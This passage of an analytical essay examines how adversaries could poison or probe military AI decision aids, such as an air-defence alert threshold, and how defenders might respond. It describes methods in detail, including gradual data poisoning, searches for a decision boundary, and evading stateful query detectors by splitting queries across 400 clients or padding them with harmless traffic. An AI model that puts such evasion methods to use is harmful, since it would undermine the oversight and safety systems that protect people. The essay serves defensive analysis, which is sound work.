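Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, found that AI had been involved and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites the same sources as saying that comparable errors had happened before and that the services share no guidelines for catching them.

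Nobody has suggested that an enemy caused this error. But if someone had planted a false shipping notice where the chatbot would find it, the analyst would have received much the same answer and written much the same report. To tell an attack from an accident, investigators would need a record of every document the chatbot had read. Even if they found a false notice, it might not prove that someone had planted it to deceive, because the open web is full of honest mistakes.

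When the planted data are flights, the air-defence crew knows whose drones they were but not whether the neighbour was training its own pilots, testing the border or teaching the decision aid. The neighbour can always claim it was training pilots. After most cyberattacks, by contrast, the victim knows that somebody broke in and has to work out who. Here no log will contain signs of a break-in, because there was none.

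### A new danger or an old one?

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026) lists among its main findings that states would struggle to distinguish a deliberate attack from the ordinary failure of a fragile model, and then to identify the attacker. RAND Europe carried out the study for the British foreign ministry, using five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure might affect relations between rival powers. Both problems raise the risk of miscalculation. Because the tools are cheap, groups other than states could also be responsible, which makes the attacker harder to identify.

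Two other findings are that attacks on AI might favour whoever strikes first over whoever defends, and that British defence would lose credibility with both allies and enemies if they believed British systems were vulnerable, whether or not that was true. Scenarios can show how one event might lead to another, but not how likely that is.

Kunertova (2026) takes a calmer view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, arguing that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but changes how much depends on the systems an enemy might attack. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, produced the study with the office of NATO's chief scientist, drawing on documents, expert interviews, a closed workshop and imagined future scenarios.

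The study's experts thought an enemy would most likely blind the sensors on surveillance platforms, flood the software with misinformation that fits no pattern, cut undersea cables, or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They did not include poisoned training data among the most likely attacks, though the study describes it as possible. The study also says that a cyberattack on data requires good intelligence, because the attacker has to find the right dataset. The experts judged people, rather than the data or the algorithms, to be the weakest part of the system.

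Hershkovitz disagrees, arguing that poisoning is new. An ordinary cyber operation needs access to a protected system and propaganda needs an audience, but poisoning may need neither, because the victim collects the material itself as part of its routine. This describes the neighbour's flights well and gives reason to doubt that defences designed against hackers would be enough. But conditioning is far older than computers, as the Egyptian exercises of 1973 suggest. AI may make its effects last longer. A new commander can reassess a border without a predecessor's assumptions, whereas every unit that installs a model also gets what it learned from the last two years of flights.

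Like the other study, Kunertova warns that complex AI systems will have accidents in the normal course of things, and that a victim will find it hard to tell foreign interference from these accidents.

### Too high or too low

Two incidents involving American warships in the Persian Gulf show that the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile can be too high or too low, though neither involved machine learning. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS *Stark*. Iraqi aircraft often attacked ships trading with Iran but had left American ships alone, so the crew tracked the jet without treating it as an enemy. The jet fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

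The Navy then encouraged its captains to act sooner against a possible attack. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

If the neighbour has raised the air-defence aid's θ, the defenders lose time. A lookout or another radar may still detect the missile, but only when it is minutes closer. Commanders who failed to see one attack may then assume that others are on the way and respond to those as well. The neighbour also takes a risk, because if θ hasn't moved, it will have started a war without the advantage it was counting on.

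A lowered θ is just as dangerous as a raised one, and an enemy might want it in order to make the defenders use up their interceptors, or to make them shoot down an airliner and lose their allies' sympathy. The enemy could also lower θ by accident. An analyst who became suspicious of flights meant to make the aid less likely to alert could label them as hostile, and the next model would then alert on every similar flight. In a crisis, the neighbour would see fighters scrambling against its routine patrols and might conclude that the defenders were about to attack.

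RAND Europe finds that where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems, an attack on the conventional forces could accidentally damage the nuclear ones. A campaign to make a radar network less sensitive might therefore affect a network that also warns of nuclear attack. Russian doctrine treats any attack on its nuclear command systems as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, according to Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. They add that past false alarms have left the Russian military also worried about missed attacks and poisoned data.

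### When suspicion does the damage

Wehsener and colleagues work on nuclear command at the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. In a study for the US State Department, they had AI researchers and policy specialists play advisers to a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role in the players' command systems grew from round to round, first merging data and then supporting decisions. In one round, an enemy attacked the decision-support AI.

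The players kept asking how they could be sure that nobody had poisoned their systems. They worried most when a decision rested on a single system that merged many sources. They also trusted human advisers more than AI tools and discounted the tools' output. Some noted that leaders who doubt a system may reject its correct outputs and accept wrong ones.

Commanders in the Chinese ship case, by contrast, believed a false report, probably because nobody had told them about the chatbot. The report had the usual format, so they read it as an analyst's work. In the exercise, the players knew when they were dealing with AI. People who doubt AI only when it is labeled won't question AI whose role isn't marked, and they may distrust labeled systems that are sound. The exercise was a discussion with no comparison group, so it can't show how large the effect is, and Wehsener and colleagues call for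 more research on that.

Doubt about a military system's output has been valuable before. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he didn't fully trust the system. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. If the missiles had been real, the same scepticism would have used up most of his country's warning time.

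How much suspicion justifies switching a system off depends on what would replace it. Suppose 10 of 100 incursions are attacks and, as before, each response adds a loss of 1 and each missed attack a loss of 20. An unpoisoned aid that catches nine attacks and raises nine false alarms leads to a total loss of 38. A poisoned aid that misses all ten attacks and raises the same nine false alarms leads to a loss of 209. A crew with no aid or other way to tell which incursions are attacks does best to respond to all of them, for a loss of 100.

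On these figures, the crew should keep the aid on unless it thinks the chance of poisoning is above 36 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss from keeping it on is 55, and switching it off to be safe nearly doubles that loss.

The neighbour can profit from this without poisoning anything. If a rumour or a faked leak persuades the defenders to drop an aid that hasn't been poisoned, their loss rises from 38 to 100. That is more than a third of the damage a successful poisoning would do, and a rumour is much cheaper than two years of drone flights. Conti counts lost confidence among the benefits of poisoning, since a rival that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human methods. Wehsener and colleagues call a related effect the "liar's dividend", where the possibility of poisoned data paralyses decisions or leads to escalation.

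RAND Europe recommends that governments agree in advance how they would recognise and respond to such an attack, share information about incidents with allies, and keep lines open to rivals so that a malfunction isn't mistaken for sabotage. It also recommends recovery plans and fallback options for military systems. Some players in the nuclear exercise suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, then asked whether anyone could do that. Gradual poisoning involves no break-in that investigators may be able to date. If the neighbour has been adding a few flights a month for two years, the defenders must either guess when it began flying to mislead the aid or throw away two years of data, including everything the aid had learned about the neighbour's new missiles.

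## How can a defender deny the adversary useful feedback?

Defenders can react less, or less predictably. With a little randomness in the air-defence aid's threshold, an adversary might need about a thousand flights to locate it instead of seven, though the aid would then miss more attacks and raise more false alarms. Denying feedback does much less against data poisoning, because an adversary can plant data without seeing how the system responds.

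### Wartime reserve modes

The oldest method is to reserve some settings for wartime. Armed forces call these wartime reserve modes, a term used in *JP 3-13.1*, a former US manual on electronic warfare. A radar may have frequencies or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in peacetime, so nobody can record them in advance and build a jammer against them. Such recording is routine. American intelligence agencies constantly update their catalogues of foreign emitters, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), and other states presumably do the same.

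A defender who saves a capability for later has to do without it now. By 1942 Britain had developed chaff, strips of foil that fill radar screens with false echoes, but held it back for more than a year, largely for fear that Germany would copy it. When British bombers first dropped it, over Hamburg in July 1943, only 12 of 791 failed to return, a much lower loss rate than usual. Using chaff earlier might have saved many of the crews lost in the meantime.

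A reserve mode also gets less testing, because crews can practise with it only where nobody is listening and cannot try it against a real opponent's jamming until war.

The air-defence aid could have a reserve threshold, with θ at 0.70 in peacetime and 0.60 in war. If the neighbour had learned from its probes that a score of 0.65 was safe, a missile with that score would cause an alert in war. Software is easier to test in secret than a radar signal because testing it transmits nothing. The defenders could run the wartime setting on each day's tracks and count the alerts without acting on them. They would learn how many false alarms to expect, but not how a tired crew would deal with them. Somebody also has to switch to the wartime setting before the first missile arrives, which is hard if the attack is a surprise.

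### Recognising a search

A classifier normally judges each input on its own. Stateful detection stores recent inputs and flags those that are suspiciously similar to one another, because someone searching for the classifier's decision boundary usually changes the input a little at a time. The owner can then block the sender or give it false answers.

Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, converts small pieces of each image into short codes and compares them with codes from earlier queries, whoever sent them. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) tested it in *The Adaptive Arms Race* against attackers that adjust to the defence. They trained attacks by trial and error to tune their own settings and, where necessary, to disguise their queries by transforming the images. They also used trial and error to train their own defence, which learned how similar a query had to be to earlier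 suspicious ones to count as part of an attack.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries on a set of small colour images. BAGS searches largely at random, while HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the model's decision boundary. OARS is an earlier method of adapting attacks to evade Blacklight.

| Defence | Version of the attack | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
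| None | Standard | 5% | 100% |
| None | Trained | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight | Standard | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight | Trained | 98% | 78% |
| Trained defence | Trained at the same time, attacker's best result | 5% | 23% |
| Trained defence | Trained at the same time, defender's best result | 0% | 1% |

Blacklight stopped most standard attacks but few of the trained ones. The trained defence did much better, though on handwritten digits the attacker's best success rate against it was still 36 per cent. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, from 91.7 per cent to 91.4 at worst.

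Blacklight rejects suspicious queries, whereas the trained defence answers them with the second most likely label. Attackers can infer from a rejection that they have been detected, and OARS was designed to use rejections to work out how different its queries need to be to avoid detection. The experiment gave OARS no explicit rejections, so the results may understate what OARS can do.

Similarity alone also causes false alarms. Stills from a fixed camera look nearly identical, and in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report tests in which Blacklight flagged at least 96% of harmless sequences of them. Their detector adds a second check. Once it has at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the model's confidence on one query helps predict its confidence on the next. Confidence tends to be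 predictable in this way when an attacker bases each query on the last answer, but not with camera stills. In the same tests, the new detector flagged all the attacks and none of the harmless sequences.

It also uses a secret random number when comparing images, so an attacker can't predict which changes will make two queries look different. OARS never succeeded against it within 50,000 queries, but succeeded against Blacklight in 35 to 55 per cent of attempts on large pictures. Lee and colleagues did not try the trained attack that had beaten Blacklight far more often. The two studies' results for OARS also differ on the small pictures, where Lee and colleagues found that it never beat Blacklight, so the studies' success rates are hard to compare.

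### Four hundred clients

Some detectors examine each user separately, so an attacker with many accounts can easily evade them. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for military command systems and critical infrastructure. Most of the team work for the German branch of Thales, a defence company, and they presented the study at a military communications conference in May.

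In one simulation, an attacker sent 2,500 queries to copy a model defended by PRADA. PRADA checks whether the differences between a client's successive queries follow the bell curve expected of normal use. It needs at least 50 queries from a client before it can run this check.

| Attack | Defence | Share of attack queries detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | PRADA for each client | 46% | 100% |
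| 400 clients taking turns | PRADA for each client | 0% | None correct |
| 400 clients taking turns | PRADA on all queries together | 83% | 100% |
| The same, hidden in 99% harmless queries | PRADA on all queries together | 99% | 1% |

When the attacker split its queries among 400 clients, each client sent only six or seven, so the detector PRADA never ran its check on any of them. Pooling the clients' queries solved that problem until the attacker added harmless queries. Attack queries then made up 1 per cent of both the attacker's traffic and the alarms, so PRADA did no better than a detector that flagged everything.

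The model in this experiment read handwritten digits, and the clients were all simulated. Schwarzer and colleagues tested only PRADA and their pooled version of it. Blacklight already pools queries and looks for similar content, so it wouldn't necessarily fail the same way. But a military network that relies on checking each user separately clearly has a gap, especially if an enemy has taken over several of its computers.

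### When the queries are aircraft

A foreign air force doesn't probe a radar through user accounts, and the radar records all its flights in one log. The neighbour could still spread its probes over different aircraft, bases and ships, or release balloons that nobody can trace to it. Each probe, and each harmless flight meant to hide it, costs far more than a query. To hide the 91 flights of the earlier threshold search at the same ratio of 99 harmless flights to each probe, the neighbour would need another 9,009 flights.

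Existing airliner traffic hides only probes that resemble airliners, and these reveal little about how the aid scores a missile. On the quiet border, 91 flights would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 120,000 harmless tracks in a year, but they would be obvious among the neighbour's military approaches, which normally number 60 a year.

Patrols, like camera stills, can resemble one another for innocent reasons, since they follow much the same route every week. The defenders could adapt the second check by Lee and colleagues to look at the aid's scores instead of the routes. A patrol's scores should vary roughly at random around an average, whereas the scores in a threshold search close in on θ. At two flights a week, 15 flights take less than two months and the whole search takes more than ten months, so the defenders would have time to notice. Seasonal weather could make innocent scores drift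 too, so a match would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove probing.

Defenders can't block a foreign air force the way a website blocks an account, but they can reveal less when it probes them. They can track a suspicious drone with cameras or listening equipment, which transmit no signal for the adversary to detect, and keep fighters ready on the ground rather than launching them. They can also encrypt crews' conversations. In the CIA's Palladium operations, the most informative feedback came from intercepted conversations, and encryption would have made it much harder to get.

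### A threshold that moves at random

Suppose the aid draws a new θ for every track, centred on 70 on the 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two-thirds of the draws then fall between 65 and 75. A drone that scores 70 now causes an alert half the time, so one flight reveals very little.

The neighbour can still find the centre by flying many drones that score close to 70 and counting the alerts. After *n* flights, the standard error of its estimate is about

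1.25 × σ / √*n*

where σ is the standard deviation of θ. Doubling the randomness therefore quadruples the number of flights needed for the same precision. A search with a fixed θ and clear feedback took seven flights to locate the threshold to within about 0.4 points either way. The table shows how many it takes to do this with 95 per cent confidence when θ is random.

The last two columns show the loss in accuracy, assuming that attacks score 85 on average and harmless tracks score 50, each with a standard deviation of 10.

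| Standard deviation of θ | Flights needed | Missed attacks | Harmless tracks that cause an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 7 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 points | About 1,000 | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 points | About 4,000 | 14.4% | 7.9% |

At two flights a week, 1,000 flights would take almost ten years. If the neighbour also misread 20 per cent of the responses, it would need about 2,750.

But the neighbour may not need such precision. If the threshold varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 17 flights scoring near its centre would locate that centre to within 3 points. The neighbour could then plan an attack that scores 55, which the aid would almost never flag. With a fixed threshold, it could have used an attack that scored 69. Randomness therefore forces the neighbour to fly its missiles in a way that looks less like an attack, and it may have no missile that can do so.

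The defenders could also draw θ once a month instead of once per track. Repeating a flight within the month would not then average out the randomness. An adversary flying twice a week gets about nine flights a month, enough for a search with perfect feedback but far short of the 91 needed when 20 per cent of the readings are wrong. But an unlucky draw would leave the aid less sensitive for the whole month.

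Alternatively, the defenders could leave θ unchanged and randomise only the response that the neighbour sees. The crew would still get every alert, so detection would be as accurate as before. If the crew did the opposite of its normal response a third of the time, the neighbour's error rate would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, and it would need about 145 repeats per step instead of 13, or roughly 1,000 flights in all. However, a third of alerts would get no fighter, which is tolerable only while an attack seems very unlikely.

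### Misleading the observer

Defenders can also choose responses that lead the adversary to a false conclusion. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for cognitive radars, whose goals a target can infer from how they divide their effort. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) proposes that the radar deliberately perform slightly below its best. It chooses responses that only just fit its real goal, so that goal looks like a poor guess to the target.

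The earlier example of the consistent radar, which had 12 units of effort, gives a simplified picture. Each day's choice would have required 15 units on the other day, so a fixed goal explained both choices by a wide margin. Suppose the radar instead chooses 3.9 units of tracking quality on aircraft A and 4.2 on aircraft B on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. Each choice still requires 12 units of effort but would have required only 12.3 on the other day, so a small measurement error could now hide the radar's consistent goal. The radar's total tracking quality falls by a tenth, from 9 units to 8.1.

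*Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) measured this trade-off in simulations where the target observes the radar imperfectly. The target used a statistical test designed to limit the risk of wrongly concluding that the radar had no consistent goal to 5 per cent. With light masking, the target made this error 11 per cent of the time, and the radar's performance loss was 0.001 on the study's scale. Heavier masking raised the error rate to 68 per cent and the loss to 0.043. In two versions with a less strict test, the radar could ensure that the target made the error, but the loss rose to 0.3 or 0.4.

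The distortion needed for masking also depends on the goal. In a simulation with perfect observation, one goal needed about a tenth as much distortion as another for the same amount of masking. Masking is harder when the target's measurements are poor, because the target then uses a test that tolerates small inconsistencies.

All this assumes that the target doesn't know about the masking. Pattanayak and colleagues leave open what would happen if it did.

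The air-defence crew could mislead the neighbour more simply, by reacting as though θ had a different value. If it reacted as though θ were 80, the neighbour might plan an attack that scores 78 and find the defenders waiting. But the attack would still happen, perhaps only because the defence had looked weak. Geist and Lohn warned that an adversary might strike first because it believed it had found a safe pattern, and this deception would encourage that belief. Reacting as though θ were 60 is safer in this respect, because it makes the defence look more sensitive than it is. But the crew would have to send up fighters for more harmless flights, which the neighbour might take as preparation for war.

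### Kerckhoffs's objection

Security engineers tend to distrust any defence that relies on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Kloft and Laskov apply this principle to learning systems, assuming that an attacker knows which algorithm the defender uses and how it works. The assumption is sensible for the air-defence aid too, because enemies capture equipment, recruit engineers and buy from the same manufacturers.

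A defender can hide its responses without hiding its design. If a crew sends up no fighter, the neighbour learns little, even if it has read the crew's orders. The calculations for a random θ likewise allow for a neighbour that knows exactly how the aid draws θ. Only the individual draws have to stay secret, and like a cipher key, they are easy to replace. The random number in the detector by Lee and colleagues works the same way.

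Wartime reserve modes fit the principle less well. A defender can set a new threshold in a minute, but may need years to replace a signal that depends on a radar's hardware if a spy copies its description. Radar masking fits the principle least well, because its inventors have published the method and its results assume an opponent who has never heard of it.

Secrecy can also prevent people from finding a system's faults. Defenders can reduce this problem by letting outside testers examine the design while withholding the current settings.

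### Poisoning without feedback

An adversary can sometimes work out how to poison a model without seeing its responses, by observing the data it learns from. The attacker in Kloft and Laskov does this by listening in on a web server's traffic. Similarly, the neighbour can use its own radars to watch many of the airliners from which the height detector learns its average. If their heights have a standard deviation of 500 metres and the neighbour sees a random tenth of the last 1,000 crossings, its estimate of the average will usually be within 100 metres. If it also knows *r*, the distance at which the detector flags an aircraft, it can fly its drones 100 metres inside the estimated boundary. Each drone would be about 10 per cent less effective, but the detector would accept nearly all of them.

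Encryption, a random fighter response or a masked radar wouldn't change any of this. A stateful detector might notice the drones, but false responses afterwards wouldn't remove their heights from the average. The neighbour would still have to guess whether the average had moved, so it might attack too early or call off an attack that would have worked.

Ignoring probes to deny the neighbour feedback can even help it poison the software's training data. The software may log the ignored flights as harmless, just like the alerts that a tired crew dismisses. The crew therefore needs to record its assessment of each flight separately from its response.

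## How can a system learn from the field without being taught by the enemy?

Defenders can filter data before training, limit how much any one observation changes the model, and test each new version before it enters service. Filters mostly catch crude attacks. Gradual poisoning is easier to catch in the tests, if defenders use recorded attacks that the enemy didn't supply and compare each new version with an older one as well as the previous one. All these defences also make the system slower to learn about real changes in how the enemy behaves.

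### Recording where a track came from

Before a radar track reaches a training set, software stores it, somebody labels it and developers select it. A hacker or an insider could alter it at any of these steps. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, deals largely with this danger. The agencies recommend using a database that accepts only new entries, so that nobody can quietly change an old one, and having whoever makes a revision sign it digitally. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, developers should stop and audit it.

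Neither signatures nor the records of origin that Britain's Ministry of Defence requires would keep out the neighbour's drone tracks, because those tracks are genuine. The database would help more if each entry also named the aircraft's likely owner. Developers could then count the neighbour's tracks, limit them or train a model without them.

A second sensor can expose tracks with no aircraft behind them. A neighbour with equipment like the CIA's Palladium could plant thousands of ghost tracks for little more than the price of electricity. If the defenders trained only on tracks that a camera had also picked up, the neighbour would have to pay for real flights again. For web data, NSA and its partners similarly suggest that developers trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Requiring a camera match would discard many genuine tracks from cloudy nights, so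 the air-defence aid would learn less about the weather an attacker might prefer.

Sensors can confirm that a drone was there but not why it came. The crew could label a flight that turned back as "unresolved" and keep it out of the harmless log until somebody found out its purpose. In the earlier hypothetical example, θ would have stayed at 0.70, because the 200 planted flights would never have counted as harmless. But most of the neighbour's patrols would stay unresolved permanently, and the aid would keep alerting for them.

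An attacker can also exploit the timing of data collection. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before a snapshot and leave editors no time to correct it. NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They recommend taking the snapshots in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. The defenders could similarly hold every track for three months before training on it, and pick at random which weeks to use. The neighbour could then no longer time its flights to fall just before an update, but a steady two-year campaign would still work as well. The model would also learn everything three months late.

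### Limiting each source's share

An obvious defence is to cap each source's share of the data, as Google's Elie Bursztein recommended for spam reports, but choosing the cap is difficult.

A cap on the neighbour's flights can be a small share of the whole log and still let θ rise considerably. In the invented example, the defenders set θ so that no more than 1 per cent of about 10,000 harmless tracks exceed it. Suppose they accept only 50 of the neighbour's 200 flights, or 0.5 per cent of the log. If the harmless scores between 0.70 and 0.80 are spread evenly, θ rises to 0.77. With a cap of ten flights, or 0.1 per cent, it rises to 0.71.

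On the quiet border, the neighbour supplies 60 of the 80 examples of hostile behaviour, and the defenders' own pilots fly the other 20. Capping the neighbour's share at 25 per cent would let in only six of its 60 examples, so the defenders would lose 54 recordings of the air force they are most likely to fight. To keep all 60, they would need another 160 examples from other sources, which is eight years of exercises at the present rate. Simulated attacks are quicker to produce, but they are based on how the defenders imagine an attack, which may differ from how the neighbour would carry one out.

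Caps also depend on knowing who sent what. If the neighbour launched some of its drones from a fishing boat, the defenders might count them as a new source with its own allowance.

### Statistics that resist extreme values

Developers can use statistics that a few odd values hardly affect, instead of discarding data. One is the median, which is the middle value when the values are in order, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values. Another is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

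Suppose ten airliners cross the border at heights of 2,600, 2,700, 2,800, 2,900, 3,000, 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,300 and 3,400 metres. The table shows what happens when drones replace the highest airliners. The trimmed mean here leaves out the lowest and highest values.

| Ten crossings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten airliners | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | 3,000 m |
| Nine airliners and one drone at 100 m | 2,670 m | 2,913 m | 2,950 m |
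| Six airliners and four drones at 2,600 m | 2,740 m | 2,725 m | 2,650 m |

One drone at an extremely low height reduces the mean height by 330 metres but the median by only 50. Four drones at less extreme heights reduce the median by 350 metres, more than they reduce the mean. Each of the four flies at a height that a real airliner also used, so no filter for odd values would remove them.

In a larger log, the protection a median gives depends on the adversary's share of the crossings. If airliner heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 metres and 5 per cent of crossings are drones, the median falls by at most 33 metres, however low the drones fly. In the detector that follows the average, the average would fall by 53 metres. If 40 per cent of crossings are drones, the median falls by at most 484 metres and the average by 667. At 50 per cent, the median offers no protection.

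The threshold θ was already a statistic of this kind. A harmless track that scores 0.99 raises it no more than one that scores 0.81. But the neighbour needed less than 1 per cent of the log to move it, whereas a median can withstand tampering with any share of the log below half.

Rubinstein and colleagues, who attacked the detector on the Abilene network, also worked on a defence. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), they replaced variance with a measure based on the median deviation, so that large swings no longer carried extra weight.

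Statistics like these slow learning because a new threat also first appears in the data as a few odd values. A model that trims the strangest 1 per cent of tracks would throw out the first recordings of a new missile.

### Rejecting data that make the model worse

Developers can also check how a track affects the model. With a method called RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), they train the model with and without each new example and drop any that lowers accuracy. A single flight that scores 0.80 would pass almost any test because it raises θ by only about 0.001, but all 200 together raise θ by 0.10.

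The defenders would do better to test the neighbour's flights as a group. They could train one model on the whole log and another without any of the neighbour's flights, then run both on recorded attacks. In the example, θ would be 0.80 with the flights and 0.70 without them. Working gradually wouldn't help the neighbour, because the comparison removes the whole campaign at once. A gap between the models still wouldn't prove that anyone planted data, and investigating it takes time.

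Another method trains several models on separate parts of the data and discards any data that most of them classify as abnormal. If each of twelve models covers one month, a burst of planted flights in June corrupts only the June model and the other eleven outvote it, but a campaign that runs all year corrupts all twelve.

NIST notes that cleaning the data works best when the attacker controls a large part of it and less well against stealthy attacks. The hardest case is an attack on one subgroup, such as low, slow flights from the east. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of planted examples need only be proportional to the size of the subgroup. NIST cites an impossibility result for defending against such attacks. The quiet border shows why. If only the neighbour ever flies low and slow from the east, the log has no other tracks of that kind to correct what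 the model learns from the neighbour's flights.

### Models that vote

Certified defences provably limit how much planted data can change a system's decisions. In Deep Partition Aggregation, developers divide the training data among many models so that each example trains only one, and the models vote on every decision. Developers assign each example using only its own content, so a planted track can't change where other tracks go and can alter at most one vote on each decision.

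Suppose 40 of 50 models vote to alert on a missile. If 14 tracks in the training data were planted, they could have changed at most 14 votes, so the aid would still have alerted without them. If an enemy instead added 14 tracks in the future, the vote could fall no further than 26 to 24. The certificate for this decision is therefore 14 tracks, whatever they contain and however slowly they arrive. It doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct, and another missile with a narrower vote would have a smaller certificate.

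Levine and Feizi, who introduced the method, published results for standard image collections in 2021. With 60,000 handwritten digits as training data, they could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images. With 50,000 small colour photographs, they could certify half against only nine planted images, or 0.018 per cent of the training data. Accuracy on the photographs was only about 70 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for an ordinary network, because each of the 50 models was trained on a fiftieth of the data. A later refinement called Finite Aggregation increased the share of photographs that could be certified by up to about 4 percentage points.

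These guarantees are too small for the quiet border. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models is guaranteed to withstand only 24 tracks, and the neighbour flies 60 missions a year. The defenders could send all the neighbour's flights to a single model, so that they influenced only one vote out of 50 however often the neighbour flew. But the other 49 models would then have only 20 exercise flights to share as examples of hostile behaviour.

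The guarantee also works against honest data. If 14 planted tracks can't change a decision, neither can 14 genuine recordings of a new missile.

NSA and its partners recommend combining several different models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Whether this works depends on how the developers train the models. If they all learn from the same radar log, they will all learn from the neighbour's flights, even if their designs differ.

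### Testing a new version before release

*Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says owners should treat a retrained model as a new model. It suggests running the new version alongside the old one before release, keeping the ability to roll back, and asking a person to check any update that diverges markedly from "the original or previous update". Which of the two owners use for comparison matters a great deal against gradual poisoning, because each update can differ only slightly from the previous one while the model drifts far from the original.

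Suppose the neighbour flies missions that score 0.80, with eight in the first month, 16 in the second, and so on up to 72 in the ninth. The defenders reset θ every month as before, and it rises by about 0.011 each time, reaching 0.80 in the ninth month. The crew gets about 108 alerts each month instead of the usual 100, because each rise in θ removes about as many alerts from harmless tracks as the neighbour's additional flights create.

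The defenders have 200 recorded attacks for testing, and the scores of ten of them are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80. Each new version misses one or two more of these ten than the version before. All nine updates pass if the test allows a new version to miss at most two more attacks than the previous version, but the third fails if the comparison is with the original. By then the neighbour has flown 48 missions, and θ has risen by about 0.02 instead of 0.10.

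This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the change was deliberate, because a version that misses more attacks is worse even if an ageing radar or a careless developer caused the change.

Overall accuracy can hide a harmful update, though. The new version might miss six low approaches from the east that the old version caught, but catch six other attacks that the old version missed. NIST observes that standard performance measures usually reveal attacks that degrade a whole model, but targeted attacks change only a small set of decisions. Testers should therefore list every recording on which the two versions disagree. Because both versions process the same recordings, the choice of test attacks can't explain a cluster of new misses from one direction.

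A fixed reference goes out of date when the defenders buy a new radar or the neighbour retires an old missile. The defenders then need a new reference, and any undetected poisoning becomes part of it. If they replaced the reference every year and allowed two extra misses each time, the neighbour would need five years instead of nine months to hide all ten attacks. The defenders could also judge each new reference by the same recordings as the first one. This would stop the extra misses from adding up over successive replacements, but it would make legitimate changes harder to approve.

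The test recordings need protection too. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a scientific advisory committee's study for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary who manipulates test data may leave important scenarios untested. Just seeing the data would help the adversary find ways to make the system fail. The recordings also have to include something like the attack the neighbour is planning. At 20 exercise flights a year, collecting 200 would take ten years, so the defenders would need simulated attacks or recordings from allies.

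The committee also mentions "battle reserve" models, presumably versions held back for war as reserve radar modes are. If the defenders had trained such a model without data from the neighbour's flights, those flights couldn't have poisoned it. Its training data would include less about the neighbour's recent aircraft, but the defenders could run it in the background and look into any track for which it and the model in service gave different results.

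Other sites could provide a similar comparison. NCSC points out that when a model learns on a local system, only that copy changes. If five radar sites each retrained on their own logs, a campaign against one would leave the other four unaffected, and the manipulated one would be easier to spot. But what one site learned about a new missile wouldn't reach the others until somebody passed it on.

If poisoned data get through anyway, the defenders can restore an older version of the system, but they still need to know which data to remove. Investigators can sometimes trace a wrong decision back to the training examples behind it, which NIST calls poison forensics. This might help them work out when a campaign took place, even if it left no trace of a break-in. But they need a wrong decision to start from, and by then a missile may already have landed.

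### Official guidance on slow manipulation

NSA and its partners advise that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. That may be a fair guess about ordinary hackers, but an analyst who applied it to the nine-month campaign would conclude that the aid was drifting. The agencies also recommend the usual remedy for drift, which is to retrain on the latest data, and that data would contain the neighbour's flights.

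This matters because the NSA calls the guidance critically relevant for the Department of Defense and its contractors. The agencies also recommend checking a model every time new data or user feedback enters it. Those checks could catch the campaign if they included an old reference.

The National Academies committee comes closest to describing the neighbour's method. It warns that an adversary may manipulate retraining data so that the model drifts in the adversary's favour, and calls this an "inherent trade-off" of learning from operations. It also wants the Air Force to study adversaries who use camouflage and concealment to influence a model's training without ever breaking into a network.

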